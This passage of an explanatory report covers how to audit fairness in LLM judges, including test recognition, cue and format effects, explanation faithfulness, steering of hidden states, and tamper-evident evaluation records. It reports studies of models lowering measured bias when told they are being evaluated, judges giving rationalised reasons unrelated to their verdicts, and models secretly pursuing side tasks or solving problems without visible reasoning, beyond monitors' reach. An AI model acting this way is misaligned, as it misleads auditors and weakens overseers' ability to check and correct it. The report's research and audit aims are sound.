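### When the model recognises the test

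In the simplest side-by-side test, the candidates are identical except for their names. This makes the purpose obvious, so a model might behave better than it would in real use. Vohra and Ravikiran compared these transparent lists of candidates with three other kinds. For each kind, they also showed the models the earlier requests and asked what the purpose had been, first as a multiple-choice question with five answers and then as an open question.

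| What differed between the four candidates | Lists with all candidates tied | Called a fairness test when choosing from five answers | Called a fairness test in the model's own words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the names, one from each racial group | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Only a hobby or neighbourhood | 100% | 100% | 89% |
| Quality and racial group | 0% | 70% | 2% |
| Quality, with names from one group | 0% | 74% | 5% |

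The ties in the first row don't show that the models are unbiased. The instructions allowed equal ranks, and a tie is the obvious answer for four identical applications. A model could tie all of them and still favour one group when real applicants differ slightly. The models also tied the candidates in every list where only a hobby or neighbourhood differed, so the ties aren't specific to race. We also can't tell whether the models tied the candidates because they recognised a test or because the applications were identical, since the two always occurred together.

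Lukk found similar behaviour when the models divided $10,000 between claimants. When the requests differed only in names, most models gave everyone the same amount almost every time. When the requests also contained different stories, the average gap between White claimants and the other groups rose from $36 to $121. Some of that increase may be due to chance, because the average counts gaps in either direction as positive, so random differences add to it.

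Lukk suggests that the models may have recognised the test or been trained on similar ones, but also that equal shares may be the right response to identical need. Lukk argues that the behaviour is specific to race and gender, noting that the models rarely gave equal shares when the requests differed in the cause of the need. But people often see the cause as a reason to give more or less, so this comparison isn't neutral. The hobby lists are a better comparison, and the models tied the candidates just as often in that test.

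#### How a disguised test works

In the lists that varied both quality and racial group, the models had a real reason to rank the candidates, and the names were less conspicuous. The design has to prevent quality and position from being confused with race. Four lists could, for example, look like this, with 1 as the strongest application and 4 as the weakest:

| | First position | Second position | Third position | Fourth position |
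|---|---|---|---|---|
| List A | White, 1 | Black, 2 | Hispanic, 3 | Asian, 4 |
| List B | Black, 3 | White, 4 | Asian, 1 | Hispanic, 2 |
| List C | Hispanic, 4 | Asian, 3 | White, 2 | Black, 1 |
| List D | Asian, 2 | Hispanic, 1 | Black, 4 | White, 3 |

Each group appears once in every position and once at every level of quality. A judge that ranked only by quality or position would therefore give all four groups the same average rank. Averaging ranks over many lists can reveal a bias that no single list would show.

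#### Measuring recognition

Whether the disguise worked depends on how the models were asked. When "a test of fairness or demographic bias" was one of the five answers offered, they chose it for 70% of the disguised lists. But they also chose it for 74% of the lists with names from only one group, so seeing that answer probably prompted many of these choices. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of the disguised lists as fairness tests. That figure may be too low, because a model can suspect a fairness test without mentioning it, and the simple keyword search used to classify the replies may have missed some that did mention it.

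*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) found that the best question also depends on the model. The study had 12 models read conversations and judge whether each came from a test or from real use. Given one of each, the models rated the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time. But questions that worked well for one model could do little better than guessing for another. A low recognition rate may therefore mean only that the auditor asked the wrong question.

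A model that recognises a test also doesn't necessarily behave differently because of it. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) studied 37 open models and found that recognition and behaviour change can diverge considerably. In *Value Leakage* (2026), telling models that a prompt was part of an evaluation greatly reduced the measured bias in almost all of them. An auditor can likewise run a fairness test with and without such a note. If the note reduces the measured bias, the test may also understate bias when a model recognises it without being told.

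### Cue, format or task?

Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) found in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* that the test format clearly affected how much dialect bias the models showed. They used 2,019 pairs of tweets with the same meaning, one in African-American Vernacular English and the other in Standard American English. Three models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on traits such as intelligence, politeness and laziness.

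When the models saw one tweet at a time, they gave the standard version better ratings on nearly every trait. Most of these gaps grew when the models saw the tweets side by side. The average effect size for DeepSeek-V3 rose by 52%. The increase was less consistent for other versions of Llama than for the one in the main test.

Naming the dialects in the prompt made the side-by-side gaps larger for two of the three models. So making the comparison obvious doesn't always make a model treat the two groups more equally.

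This seems to contradict Vohra and Ravikiran, who found no clear effect of format. But the two studies also used different cues (dialect and names) and different tasks (rating traits and assessing applications). Other studies suggest that both differences matter.

In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) varied only the cue that signalled a user's race or gender. Three models gave medical, salary and legal advice, and the cue was a name, an earlier conversation, an explicit statement or, for race only, dialect. In eight of the nine combinations of model and type of advice, two cues for race gave clear differences in opposite directions. Dialect often produced a difference between Black and White users, but names usually produced almost none.

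One reason may be that models don't always infer race from a name. When asked to guess the user's race, GPT-5.2 identified users with typically Black names as Black only 9% to 36% of the time, depending on the list of names, compared with 99% when the prompt stated the user's race. However, a model can react to dialect without inferring race. OLMo 2 never guessed from dialect that a user was Black, yet dialect changed its advice more than it changed the other two models' advice. People who write in that dialect would still get different treatment.

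The result also depends on the type of work being graded. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models*, Jadhav (2026) had models grade work that varied in writing style, including non-native phrasing, but not in the correctness of its content. Style strongly affected essay grades, even when the models were told not to be biased, but had little effect on mathematics and programming grades. A grader may have good reason to consider style in an essay, so the essay results don't prove unfairness unless the rubric excludes style.

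| Study | What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vohra and Ravikiran | Format | Names as the cue, same applications | No clear change |
| Kondapally and colleagues | Format | Dialect as the cue, same traits | Mostly larger gaps side by side |
| Tonneau and colleagues | Cue | Advice to one user at a time | Opposite directions in 8 of 9 combinations |
| Jadhav | Task | Same kinds of writing style | Large effects on essays, small ones elsewhere |

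The cue probably explains much of the difference, because dialect gives the model much more to react to than a name does. The task may also contribute, since asking about traits such as "sophistication" encourages the model to judge wording. Comparing these studies cannot separate the causes. That would take one experiment in which the same applications signal race by name in one version and by dialect in another, and the same models both rate them individually and rank them.

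The most relevant cue in the 1,000 answers is the writing itself, so the auditor should compare native and non-native phrasings of the same answer. The judge should grade each phrasing separately, because that is how it grades the real answers.

### Higher scores and lower accuracy

Even with the same cue, format and task, the result can depend on what the auditor measures. In *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems*, Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues (2026) applied nine measures to a system that matches candidates with jobs. Changing details such as gender or age had acceptable effects on scores and shortlists, but results were borderline for how many places candidates moved in the ranking and how well the top of the list was ordered by merit. One of the borderline results was for the neutral résumés, which had no added demographic detail, so a borderline result on that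 measure isn't enough to show bias.

Two studies of language show how much the measures can differ. In *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (Zhou, Resck and colleagues, 2026), judges scored identical content in 23 languages. Hindi and Hebrew got some of the highest scores, and Italian, French and Spanish some of the lowest. The gap was about half a point on a five-point scale.

*Fairness or Fluency?* (Zhou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measured how often judges picked the correct answer to a question when shown two. Accuracy was highest in European languages and lowest in Swahili and Yoruba, where some judges did little better than guessing.

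These results are compatible because a judge can score a language generously and still rank its answers correctly, or be inaccurate without being generous. Suppose half the answers in each language are good and deserve to pass:

| The judge's behaviour in a language | Good answers that pass | Weak answers that pass | Overall pass rate | Picks the better of a good and a weak answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
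| Grades correctly | 100% | 0% | 50% | Always |
| Adds half a point to every score, enough to pass the weak answers | 100% | 100% | 100% | Always |
| Can't tell good from weak | 50% | 50% | 50% | Half the time |

An auditor who checks only whether the judge picks the better answer will miss the generous scoring. Comparing pass rates alone won't reveal the guessing, even though it causes half of the good answers to fail.

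The first of these mistakes happens in practice. Zhou, Resck and colleagues found that one model picked the better answer 93% of the time in English and 87% in Ukrainian. With the same pass mark for all languages, it accepted 23% of the English answers and 67% of the Ukrainian ones. Adjusting the scores separately for each language reduced such gaps by 61% on average but couldn't remove them completely, partly because scores are more spread out in some languages than in others.

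The advantage can also reverse when answers in different languages are compared directly. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also had judges choose between a correct and an incorrect answer when one was in English and the other in another language. When the question was in English, most judges were more accurate if the correct answer was in English too. This suggests that they favoured English, despite an instruction in the prompt to ignore the language. Zhou, Luo and colleagues also cite earlier studies in which judges gave lower scores to answers in languages with little training text, the opposite of what Zhou, Resck and colleagues found. An auditor therefore can't assume which languages a judge favours and has to test for this with the evaluation's own format and pass mark.

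### When typos look like bias

Auditors also use language models to detect bias in text, and these judges can make mistakes. *When Noise Fabricates Bias* (Ryu, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested four of them on 3,822 short texts about two people. Each text answered a question that might invite a stereotype. In one example, the question was which of two employees lacked stamina, and the judge knew only that one of them was exhausted by noon. The judges decided whether each text pointed to one person, which the study counts as biased, or to neither. Ryu and colleagues then added typos to about 30% of the words and had the judges decide again.

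| Judge | Verdicts that changed from neutral to biased | Verdicts that changed from biased to neutral |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 |

Typos should not create bias, but they made the three smaller judges report more of it. The imbalance for GPT-5.4 could be due to chance. Informal spelling and missing punctuation had similar effects on the weaker judges.

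Ryu and colleagues didn't check whether the new verdicts matched a stereotype. A changed verdict would be wrong whatever its cause, but some of the changes may have little to do with how the judge understands bias, because it may have failed to recognise a misspelled name.

Suppose an auditor uses one of the weaker judges to look for bias in human graders' comments on the 1,000 answers. If the graders typed their comments on non-native speakers' answers more hastily, the typos alone could make those comments look more biased to the judge. To check for this, the auditor can take comments that people have already labelled, add typos to a copy of each, and count how many verdicts change in each direction. If most of the changes are from neutral to biased, the auditor should correct the spelling in all the comments before the judge reads them, or use a judge that passes this test.

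## Whether a judge's reasons explain its verdicts

A judge's explanation can sound convincing even if it had nothing to do with the verdict. In *Explanation Fairness in Large Language Models*, Veldanda (2026) gave five language models a decision, such as the rejection of a job applicant, and asked them to justify it, then asked them to justify the opposite decision in the same case. The models justified the opposite decision in all but four of 400 comparisons, and those four were missing because of technical errors. A good explanation is therefore weak evidence for a verdict, since the model could probably have written a good one for the opposite verdict too.

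An explanation is *faithful* if it names the features that actually produced the verdict. Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026), in *Faithful or Fabricated?*, contrast this with *rationalised* explanations, which persuade people but cite features that didn't cause the decision. Faithful explanations can still be hard to understand. *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations* (2025) describes software that summarises a judge's behaviour as a set of rules. The rules were highly faithful, but participants in a user study struggled to understand them.

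An explanation can influence the verdict only if the judge writes it before the verdict, and even then it may have no influence.

### Three tests of a stated reason

If the evaluators stored the exact prompts and the judge's explanations, an auditor can test the explanations by having the judge grade altered copies of the answers.

The most direct test of a judge's stated reason is to reverse the feature it cites. If the judge failed an answer for lack of evidence, the auditor adds good evidence and checks whether the answer passes more often. If it doesn't, another fault may be enough to fail the answer, so the auditor should also try correcting every fault the judge listed. If it does pass more often, the extra length might be the cause, which the auditor can test by instead adding an equally long passage without evidence to the original answer.

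A counterfactual test can check details that the judge didn't mention, such as the writer's name or the spelling. If changing them affects the verdict more than chance would, the explanation left out something that mattered. Veldanda cites an earlier study in which models gave answers based on stereotypes, but their written reasoning often didn't mention the stereotyped feature. These tests can't prove an explanation is complete, because auditors can only change the features they think of.

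If there is a rubric, the auditor can have the judge score each item in a separate request, so that it can't adjust the item scores to fit a total. If the scores add up to a pass but the overall verdict is a fail, something else influenced the verdict. The auditor can also compare native and non-native speakers with the same total score. If the non-native speakers pass less often, the rubric items don't fully explain the gap. But this check misses any bias that lowers the item scores.

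### Why did answer 417 fail?

Suppose the evaluators raise the token limit and have the judge grade answer 417 again. The judge now finishes its explanation and fails the answer, stating that "the second claim lacks evidence". The auditor prepares three altered versions of the answer and has the judge grade each one 20 times at a temperature above zero (the results are invented).

| Version of answer 417 | Passes in 20 runs |
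|---|---|
| Original | 2 |
| Evidence added for the second claim | 4 |
| Language errors corrected | 14 |
| Both changes | 19 |

The judge's stated reason did not include the language errors, but correcting them raised the pass rate by 60 percentage points, far more than chance would explain. Adding evidence raised it by only 10 points, with a margin of error of about 22 points. In the last row, evidence appears to matter more once the errors are gone, but the difference between 14 and 19 could still be chance. The stated reason may therefore be partly true, but it omits the language errors, which had the largest effect.

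Scoring the rubric items separately supports the same conclusion. Suppose the rubric has four items worth five points each, and an answer needs 12 points to pass. Answer 417 gets 4, 2, 4 and 3, a total of 13. The 2 is for evidence, which is indeed the answer's weakest point, but the total is still enough to pass.

Alternatively, the errors may have made the second claim so hard to follow that the judge missed evidence that was already there. To test this, the auditor can add similar errors to an answer that passed, without changing its evidence. If the judge then fails that answer for lack of evidence, the errors must have led to the complaint, either because the judge misread the text or because it invented a reason.

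Testing one answer can't show whether the judge often gives this reason when the real problem is language, so the auditor has to repeat the test on many failed answers from both groups.

### What labels do to verdicts and explanations

Tapwal and colleagues tested whether judges' verdicts depend on labels that should be irrelevant. Five small open-weight judges compared pairs of summaries with the same content, all written by one language model. Labels attributed one summary in each pair to a language model and the other to older summarising software. After a judge had chosen, the researchers told it that the labels were the wrong way round. The judges then changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. To tell how many of these changes the labels caused, we would also need to know how often the judges change their verdicts when asked again without new information.

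Telling the judges to consider accuracy, completeness, conciseness and fluency barely helped, with 76% to 82% of verdicts still changing. A stricter method reduced this to 5% to 22%. The judge first had to write notes on each criterion, quoting the text that supported them, and then score the summaries using only those notes, without editing them. But with the labels hidden, judges using this method called 82% to 94% of the pairs a tie, while the ordinary prompt produced almost no ties. Ties are sensible for summaries with the same content, but they also leave fewer preferences to reverse.

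The explanations changed even when the verdict stayed the same. Tapwal and colleagues report an average change of 0.75 to 0.81 on a scale where 0 means identical. This is surprisingly high, because by their formula two explanations of the same choice would be close to opposites. The figure may instead be the share of explanations that changed noticeably. Some rewording is also harmless, since any change to a prompt can alter a model's wording.

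A test with padded summaries is easier to interpret. Tapwal and colleagues added redundant text to one summary and used software to check whether the explanation echoed this cue, for example by treating the padding as useful detail. With the ordinary prompt, 30% to 55% of explanations did, compared with 15% to 26% with the stricter method. These figures are rough because the study has no margins of error and covers only summaries.

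### Explanations that look good

*Evaluating the Reliability and Fidelity of Automated Judgment Systems* (Biskupski and Kleber, March 2026) examined how good a judge's explanations look to a reader. The study used 37 models and five types of prompt to assess 534 items for problems such as harmful advice or factual errors. One person had labelled the correct verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber then read some of the explanations from three models.

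GPT-4o and the open-weight model QwQ wrote high-quality explanations in up to 98% of cases, and the smaller Qwen2.5 7B did so in 80% to 86%, depending on the prompt. Qwen2.5 7B's explanations were sometimes too general or didn't fit its verdict. The few poor explanations from the two stronger models occurred because the model interpreted the task differently from the person who labelled the items.

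These ratings measure the quality of the explanations, not their faithfulness, because nobody altered the items to test whether the stated reasons affected the verdicts. Biskupski and Kleber also found that verdicts with higher-rated explanations tended to be more accurate. This is encouraging, but readers who know that a verdict is wrong may rate its explanation lower for that reason.

Using a model to check the explanations is unreliable. When Biskupski and Kleber asked LLM judges to review their own reasoning and correct any mistakes, accuracy fell for nearly all of them, though only slightly for the strongest. In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (2026), language models rated explanations of court decisions. Their agreement with a legal expert was at best fair, and even that was uncertain because there were only 30 documents.

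### Looking inside the judge

Altering the text can show that a feature affects the verdict, but not what happens inside the model. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) studied both in *Inside the Unfair Judge*. They added seven surface cues, one at a time, to answers to 4,500 questions from nine benchmarks. Each cue had a favourable and an unfavourable version. Seven judges scored the answers from 1 to 10. The table shows the average change in score for Llama 3.1 8B.

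| Cue | What the favourable version added | Favourable version | Unfavourable version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prestige | "GPT-4:" before the answer (the unfavourable version used "GPT-2:") | +0.01 | −0.38 |
| Verbosity | A few phrases that add no meaning | +0.16 | −0.60 |
| Bandwagon | A note that 92% of reviewers found the answer helpful | −0.46 | −1.56 |
| Authority | A plausible academic citation | +0.02 | −0.79 |
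| Sentiment | A few neutral, scholarly terms | +0.17 | −0.07 |
| Refinement | A claim that someone had carefully revised the answer | +0.78 | −0.57 |
| Diversity | A note that the author belongs to a well-regarded social group | −0.19 | −0.94 |

Unfavourable cues lowered the average score with every judge, by between 0.36 points for GPT-4.1 and 0.94 for Qwen3 14B. Favourable cues usually had little effect, and two lowered Llama's scores.

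Some of these cues may be relevant. A judge might reasonably take bad reviews into account or mark down an invented citation. The unfavourable diversity cue could describe the author as an extremist, so its effect doesn't show how the judge treats people of different ethnicities or genders.

#### Finding and changing the internal signal

Xu and colleagues analysed the internal calculations of three open-weight judges: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 14B and Gemma 3 12B. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer passes a long list of numbers, its *hidden state*, to the next. The researchers recorded the hidden states at the last token of the prompt, with and without each cue, and looked for the direction in which the cue shifted them.

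Suppose the judge's hidden state had only two numbers, (5, 2) for a plain answer and (5, −1) for the same answer with bad reviews. The reviews shift the state by (0, −3). If this shift affects the score, adding (0, −3) while the judge grades the plain answer should lower the score as the reviews would. Subtracting it while the judge grades the answer with the reviews should restore the plain answer's score.

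To find the real directions, Xu and colleagues used answers whose score changes met a two-point threshold. They compared six statistical methods, of which three summarised how the hidden states had moved, for example by averaging, and three found the boundary that best separated the hidden states with and without the cue. The two groups of methods gave related but not identical directions, with a similarity of 0.55 to 0.65, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means unrelated. The cues became easier to tell apart in later layers.

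They then tested three of the unfavourable cues by changing the hidden state in one layer while the judge was grading. Adding a cue's direction to the hidden state when the judge graded answers without the cue reproduced the lower scores, and subtracting it when the answers had the cue brought the scores back close to normal. At least 93% of the outputs were still valid. A random change of the same size had at most about a tenth of the effect. Using a different cue's direction had 40% to 50% of the effect, which suggests that the cues partly share a mechanism.

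The experiment shows that these internal changes are enough to shift the scores. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't show whether the judge normally arrives at biased scores this way.

#### Does it work for other judges?

The other two open-weight judges showed similar internal patterns, but the directions carried over only partly from one model to another, so an auditor has to find them again for each judge.

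For Llama, the directions worked fairly well on new subjects. Xu and colleagues used them to predict which answers with an unfavourable cue would lose at least one point. Given one answer that lost points and one that didn't, a simple formula assigned the first a higher risk 82% of the time on three new benchmarks and 85% of the time on familiar ones. A language model given only the text scored 63%, and guessing would give 50%. A more complicated predictor did better on familiar benchmarks (93%) but worse on new ones (75%).

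These methods require the model's weights, because the auditor has to read and change the numbers passed between its layers as it runs. A hosted service returns text, so Xu and colleagues could study GPT-4.1 only through its scores. An auditor would need the provider's help to examine a hosted judge this way.

The judges in the main experiments gave scores without written reasoning, so the study doesn't test whether explanations are faithful. But an auditor could use the method to test this. If a judge's stated reason is missing evidence but its hidden state has moved in the direction linked to bad reviews, the auditor can subtract that direction and see whether the verdict changes.

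### Do some groups get better explanations?

A judge could treat two groups equally in its verdicts but give one of them less useful explanations. Veldanda's May 2026 study looked for such differences in 80 scenarios from hiring, medical triage, lending and law. Each scenario appeared in two versions that differed only in the person's apparent group. The prompt stated the decision, so the models only had to explain it.

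The explanations differed on all eight of Veldanda's measures, including length, tone and reading difficulty. Their lengths differed by 30 words on average, but this figure doesn't show which explanations were longer, and Veldanda had no reruns of the same version to show how much of the difference could be due to chance.

The differences that take direction into account are more informative.

| Comparison | Pairs | Difference in words | Difference in distinct reasons |
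|---|---|---|---|
| Women compared with men | 105 | +17.3 | +1.25 |
| Racial minorities compared with White people | 145 | −2.2 | +0.44 |
| Older compared with younger people | 75 | −2.6 | −0.31 |
| Muslims compared with Christians | 40 | −14.2 | −1.55 |

Both differences for women passed the usual 5% threshold, as did the smaller number of reasons for Muslims. But the 40 pairs for religion come from only eight scenarios, each given to five models, so they aren't 40 independent observations. Veldanda tested 25 differences of this kind, and about one would pass the threshold by chance. The result for Muslims justifies a larger test but is not yet firm evidence of a disadvantage.

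Qwen3 32B had the largest gaps in length, averaging 74 words. It sometimes wrote fewer than ten words for one person and several paragraphs for the other. The limit of 512 tokens per output may be the cause. Qwen3 can write out its reasoning before the explanation, and Veldanda removed this reasoning before measuring the text. If the reasoning counted towards the limit, some explanations may have broken off early, as the judge's first comment on answer 417 did. The raw outputs would show whether this happened.

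Veldanda also tried telling the two models with the largest gaps to ignore personal characteristics, or to give everyone equally detailed explanations. Neither instruction significantly reduced the differences in length or tone.

### Reasoning that auditors can't see

Many models write out their reasoning before the final answer, but an auditor may get only a summary of it or nothing at all. In *Early work on monitorability evaluations* (2026), the research organisation METR tested whether other models, acting as monitors, could catch GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 secretly working on a side task. METR had GPT-5's full reasoning but only summaries of Claude's. Seeing this material raised the share the monitors caught by more than 50 percentage points for GPT-5 but by much less for Claude. METR thinks the summaries may be part of the reason, though the monitors also caught Claude very often without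 seeing them.

A summary of a judge's reasoning could likewise leave out the step that decided the verdict. The judgement record should therefore show whether the stored reasoning is complete, summarised or missing.

Even a judge's complete written reasoning may omit the step that decided its verdict. In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* warned that several of the properties that let people oversee AI systems are weakening. The accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), adds that some are weakening faster than expected. One of the tests measured the difficulty of the mathematics problems a model can solve without writing down any steps. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition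 student an estimated 40 minutes, while earlier models managed only those that would take about six.

Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues estimate that the length of tasks models can complete without written reasoning has doubled roughly every year (*Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*). Wang, Pachocki and colleagues at OpenAI link this ability to better initial training (*What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, 2026). They also find that later training can make models better at controlling what they write in their reasoning, and they expect written reasoning to become less useful for monitoring as models improve.

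None of these studies tested judges. But grading a short answer is usually much easier than solving a 40-minute mathematics problem, so a strong judge could probably reach a verdict without writing out its reasoning. Any reasoning it did write might then have little to do with the verdict.

### Why store the reasons anyway?

Written reasoning is still informative. In OpenAI's *Evaluating chain of thought monitorability*, monitors that read a model's reasoning did far better than monitors that saw only its actions and final outputs. Evaluators also need the stated reasons to run any of the tests above.

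Explanations are especially useful for finding where the judge has misunderstood the rubric. If the judge writes that an answer fails because it cites only one source, and the rubric asks for only one, the evaluators can see the mistake without any experiment. They can then search the other explanations for the same misreading, correct the instructions and regrade the answers. From the verdicts alone, they would see only that more answers had failed than expected.

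People also need a stated reason to contest a verdict effectively, whether or not the law entitles them to one. If the judge fails a student's answer for lacking evidence, the student can point to the evidence in it, and a person can check. This works even if the stated reason isn't what led the judge to its verdict, because the evaluators have to defend that reason.

The student is worse off if the stated reason is true but didn't decide the verdict. The writer of answer 417 might spend a week finding better evidence and fail again because of the language errors. Evaluators should therefore test a sample of explanations before sending them out, by correcting the faults the judge named and checking whether the answers then pass.

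## Who can check an evaluation, and what rules and guidance require

A student who failed, a journalist, a researcher and a regulator may all want to check the same evaluation, but they rarely have the same access to it. What each can learn about its fairness depends mostly on whether they can see the records and run the judge.

### Four levels of access

| What the auditor has | A fairness claim they can test | A fairness claim they can't test |
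|---|---|---|
| Published scores | Whether chance could explain the gap between two groups | Whether unreadable outputs widened the gap |
| Full records | Whether the judge saw the writers' names | Whether another name would have changed the verdict |
| Permission to run the judge | Whether changing the name changes the pass rate | Whether an internal signal linked to dialect lowers the score |
| The model's weights | Whether removing that signal raises the score | Whether good writing should mean standard English |

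With the pass rates of 62% and 56% and the size of each group, a reader can calculate that the 6-point gap has a margin of error of about 6.1 points, which just includes a gap of zero. The reader can't calculate this if the evaluators publish only an overall accuracy.

An auditor with full records has too much to read. *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*, from NIST's AI centre, CAISI, describes tools that use language models to search evaluation logs for mistakes and cheating. An auditor could use similar tools to search the judge's comments for signs of bias, but would then need to check those tools against human labels too.

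People who can run the judge can also try other judges. *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of emotional intelligence in language models, takes some of its scores from a single judge, Mistral Large. It therefore comes with a program that regrades the stored answers with other judges and saves the new scores separately for comparison.

An auditor who has the model's weights without any of the stored verdicts can show how the model judges new answers, but not how it judged the answers from the 1,000 writers.

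### Making a record trustworthy

Auditors usually get their records from the evaluators, who may have reasons to change them. The Box Commons, a group that promotes certification for AI agents, argues in its *Comment on NIST AI 800-2* (2026) that once results decide who gets a certificate, evaluators have to be independent and document who has handled the evidence. Four technical methods can help.

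#### Fingerprints published in advance

A cryptographic hash, the kind of short code that can identify an answer in the records, can also identify a whole file. Changing a single character gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash. Before grading, the evaluators can publish the hash of a file that contains the answers, the rubric, the judge's prompt and the rule for unreadable outputs. When they release the file later, anyone can recompute the hash, and a match shows that the file hasn't changed since the hash was published. If the evaluators changed the rule to leave out the 30 unreadable outputs after seeing that this narrows the gap, the hashes wouldn't match.

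A match doesn't prove that the revealed file was the only one. The evaluators could publish fingerprints for five different rubrics and later reveal only the one that gave the best result. A public register with one entry per evaluation would make this harder.

Fingerprints can also leak information. If the evaluators publish the fingerprint of "answer 417: fail", anyone can compute the fingerprints of "answer 417: pass" and "answer 417: fail" and see which one matches. Adding a long secret random number to the text before computing its fingerprint prevents this.

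A student can check that their verdict is in the record without seeing anyone else's. The evaluators compute a fingerprint for each of the 1,000 records, join the fingerprints in pairs, compute a fingerprint for each pair, and repeat until one is left, which they publish. This structure is called a *Merkle tree*. To check record 417, the student needs that record and ten other fingerprints, because ten rounds of pairing are enough for 1,024 records.

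#### Signed logs

Evaluators can sign each log entry with a private key, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. If each entry also contains a hash (a digital fingerprint) of the previous one, changing or deleting an entry causes a mismatch in the entry that follows. However, whoever holds the private key can rewrite the whole log and sign it again. To make this detectable, the evaluators have to send the latest hash regularly to an outsider, such as a regulator.

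A signed log proves who vouched for the entries and that nobody has changed them since, but not that they are true, because evaluators can sign a false verdict as easily as a true one. A signature from the model's provider on each output would be stronger evidence, since the evaluators couldn't forge it.

#### Rejudging a random sample

An auditor who suspects that recorded verdicts are false can run the judge again, but has to allow for chance. Suppose 5% of verdicts normally change when the judge is rerun. Among 200 randomly chosen answers, about 10 verdicts should change, usually between 4 and 16. If 30 change, chance is an unlikely explanation, but the cause may be an updated model or different settings rather than false records.

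A result within the expected range does not rule out altered verdicts. Evaluators could produce a 6-point gap by altering only 30 verdicts in one group of 500. The auditor would then find about 15 changes in the sample, and more than 16 only about 40% of the time. Rejudging all 1,000 answers detects this much more reliably. Chance alone should change about 50 verdicts, and rarely more than 63, but with 30 altered verdicts the expected number is 77. Counting the changes in each direction also helps, because the alterations would tend to disadvantage one group.

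Others must be able to check that the sample is random. *Bringing analytic rigor to agentic AI for science* (2026), which presents an AI system for analysing brain scans, describes a human check of 272 automatically graded results, a random 20% of the total. The reviewers confirmed 261 of the verdicts, and the other 11 were off by one step in severity. The paper gives the seed, 20260630, so anyone with the data can draw the same sample.

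Evaluators could try many seeds and publish the one that gives the sample that makes their results look best. This seed looks like a date, which makes that less likely here. It would be safer to publish the fingerprint of the verdicts first and then take the seed from something nobody controls, such as the next public lottery draw.

#### Attested hardware

Some chips can run a program in a protected area and sign a statement of what is running there, using a key the manufacturer built in. If the program is an LLM judge, the statement can include fingerprints of the weights, the prompt and the output. An outsider can then verify that the model gave that output for that prompt, without receiving the weights. A provider could use these statements to prove that it didn't switch models between March and April.

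The proof depends on the security of the chip and its key. The evaluators could also run the judge five times and keep only the verdict they liked best, unless the log must include every run.

None of the four methods shows that the rubric was fair. Evaluators can sign, attest and repeat verdicts from an unreasonable rubric, such as one that fails every answer with more than three language errors, regardless of the answer's content.

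### Privacy and secret questions

A fairness audit needs information that essay writers may not want shared. The auditor can't compare groups without knowing which group each writer belongs to, and removing the names from an essay doesn't make it anonymous if the writer describes their home town and illness.

Publishing the questions also lets developers train later models on them, so high scores may no longer show how well those models handle new questions. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's innovation ministry, recommends holding back part of the test set. The held-back questions also serve as a control, because a model that does much better on the published questions has probably seen them. But developers can use the published questions to generate similar training material, so ISED thinks evaluators would have to hold back a large share to reduce the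 risk substantially.

ISED also wants evaluators to disclose the judge's prompt and version. They can publish the prompt template and share the filled-in prompts, which contain the questions and official answers, only with auditors. Publishing even the template carries some risk, since students or developers who know the judge's criteria can tailor answers to them.

The usual compromise is controlled access. ISED distinguishes between what evaluators tell the public, what they share with trusted bodies such as governments, and what they give developers to help them fix problems. NIST is setting up a programme of this type called AI Technology Evaluation. According to NIST, data owners contribute a task and a dataset that nobody else can access. Defense One (2026) reports that developers submit their models for testing. The first tasks involve images in quantum science, genomics and public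 safety, not grading.

The same arrangement would suit a fairness audit. A school could give the testing body its students' answers and group labels, and the provider could give it the judge. The testing body would run the name swaps and report only the number of verdicts that changed in each direction. This would also have worked for the contact-centre calls that the company couldn't release. The public would have to trust the testing body, so the testing body should publish its method and any ties to the provider. It should also avoid reporting results for very small groups, because a result for three students could reveal an individual's verdict.

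### What NIST and the International Network recommend

In January 2026 NIST released a draft guide, NIST AI 800-2, *Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations of Language Models*. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* explains that the guide is voluntary and mainly for technical staff. The comment period ended on 31 March.

NIST doesn't appear to have finalised the guide. A list of announcements by NIST's AI centre, which runs to late November 2026, includes no final version, but the list is incomplete because it also omits the January draft. The centre announced its newest guide on 24 November in NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026). That guide is also a draft and covers a different kind of evaluation.

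The AI 800-2 draft has nine practices, from defining the objective to reporting results. According to Smith (2026), in *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices*, NIST advises evaluators to give confidence intervals or standard errors and to avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark measured. Smith adds that NIST considers automated benchmarks less suitable for subjective tasks. That is a reason for caution about essay grading.

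NIST suggests that evaluators consider publishing results for individual items as well as averages, and describes releasing transcripts as an emerging practice. In Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), researchers supported both practices but asked NIST to go further. NIST's draft treats the number of runs per item mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. The researchers want repeated runs to be a basic requirement, with the variation on each task reported. They use five runs per task in their own work on AI agents.

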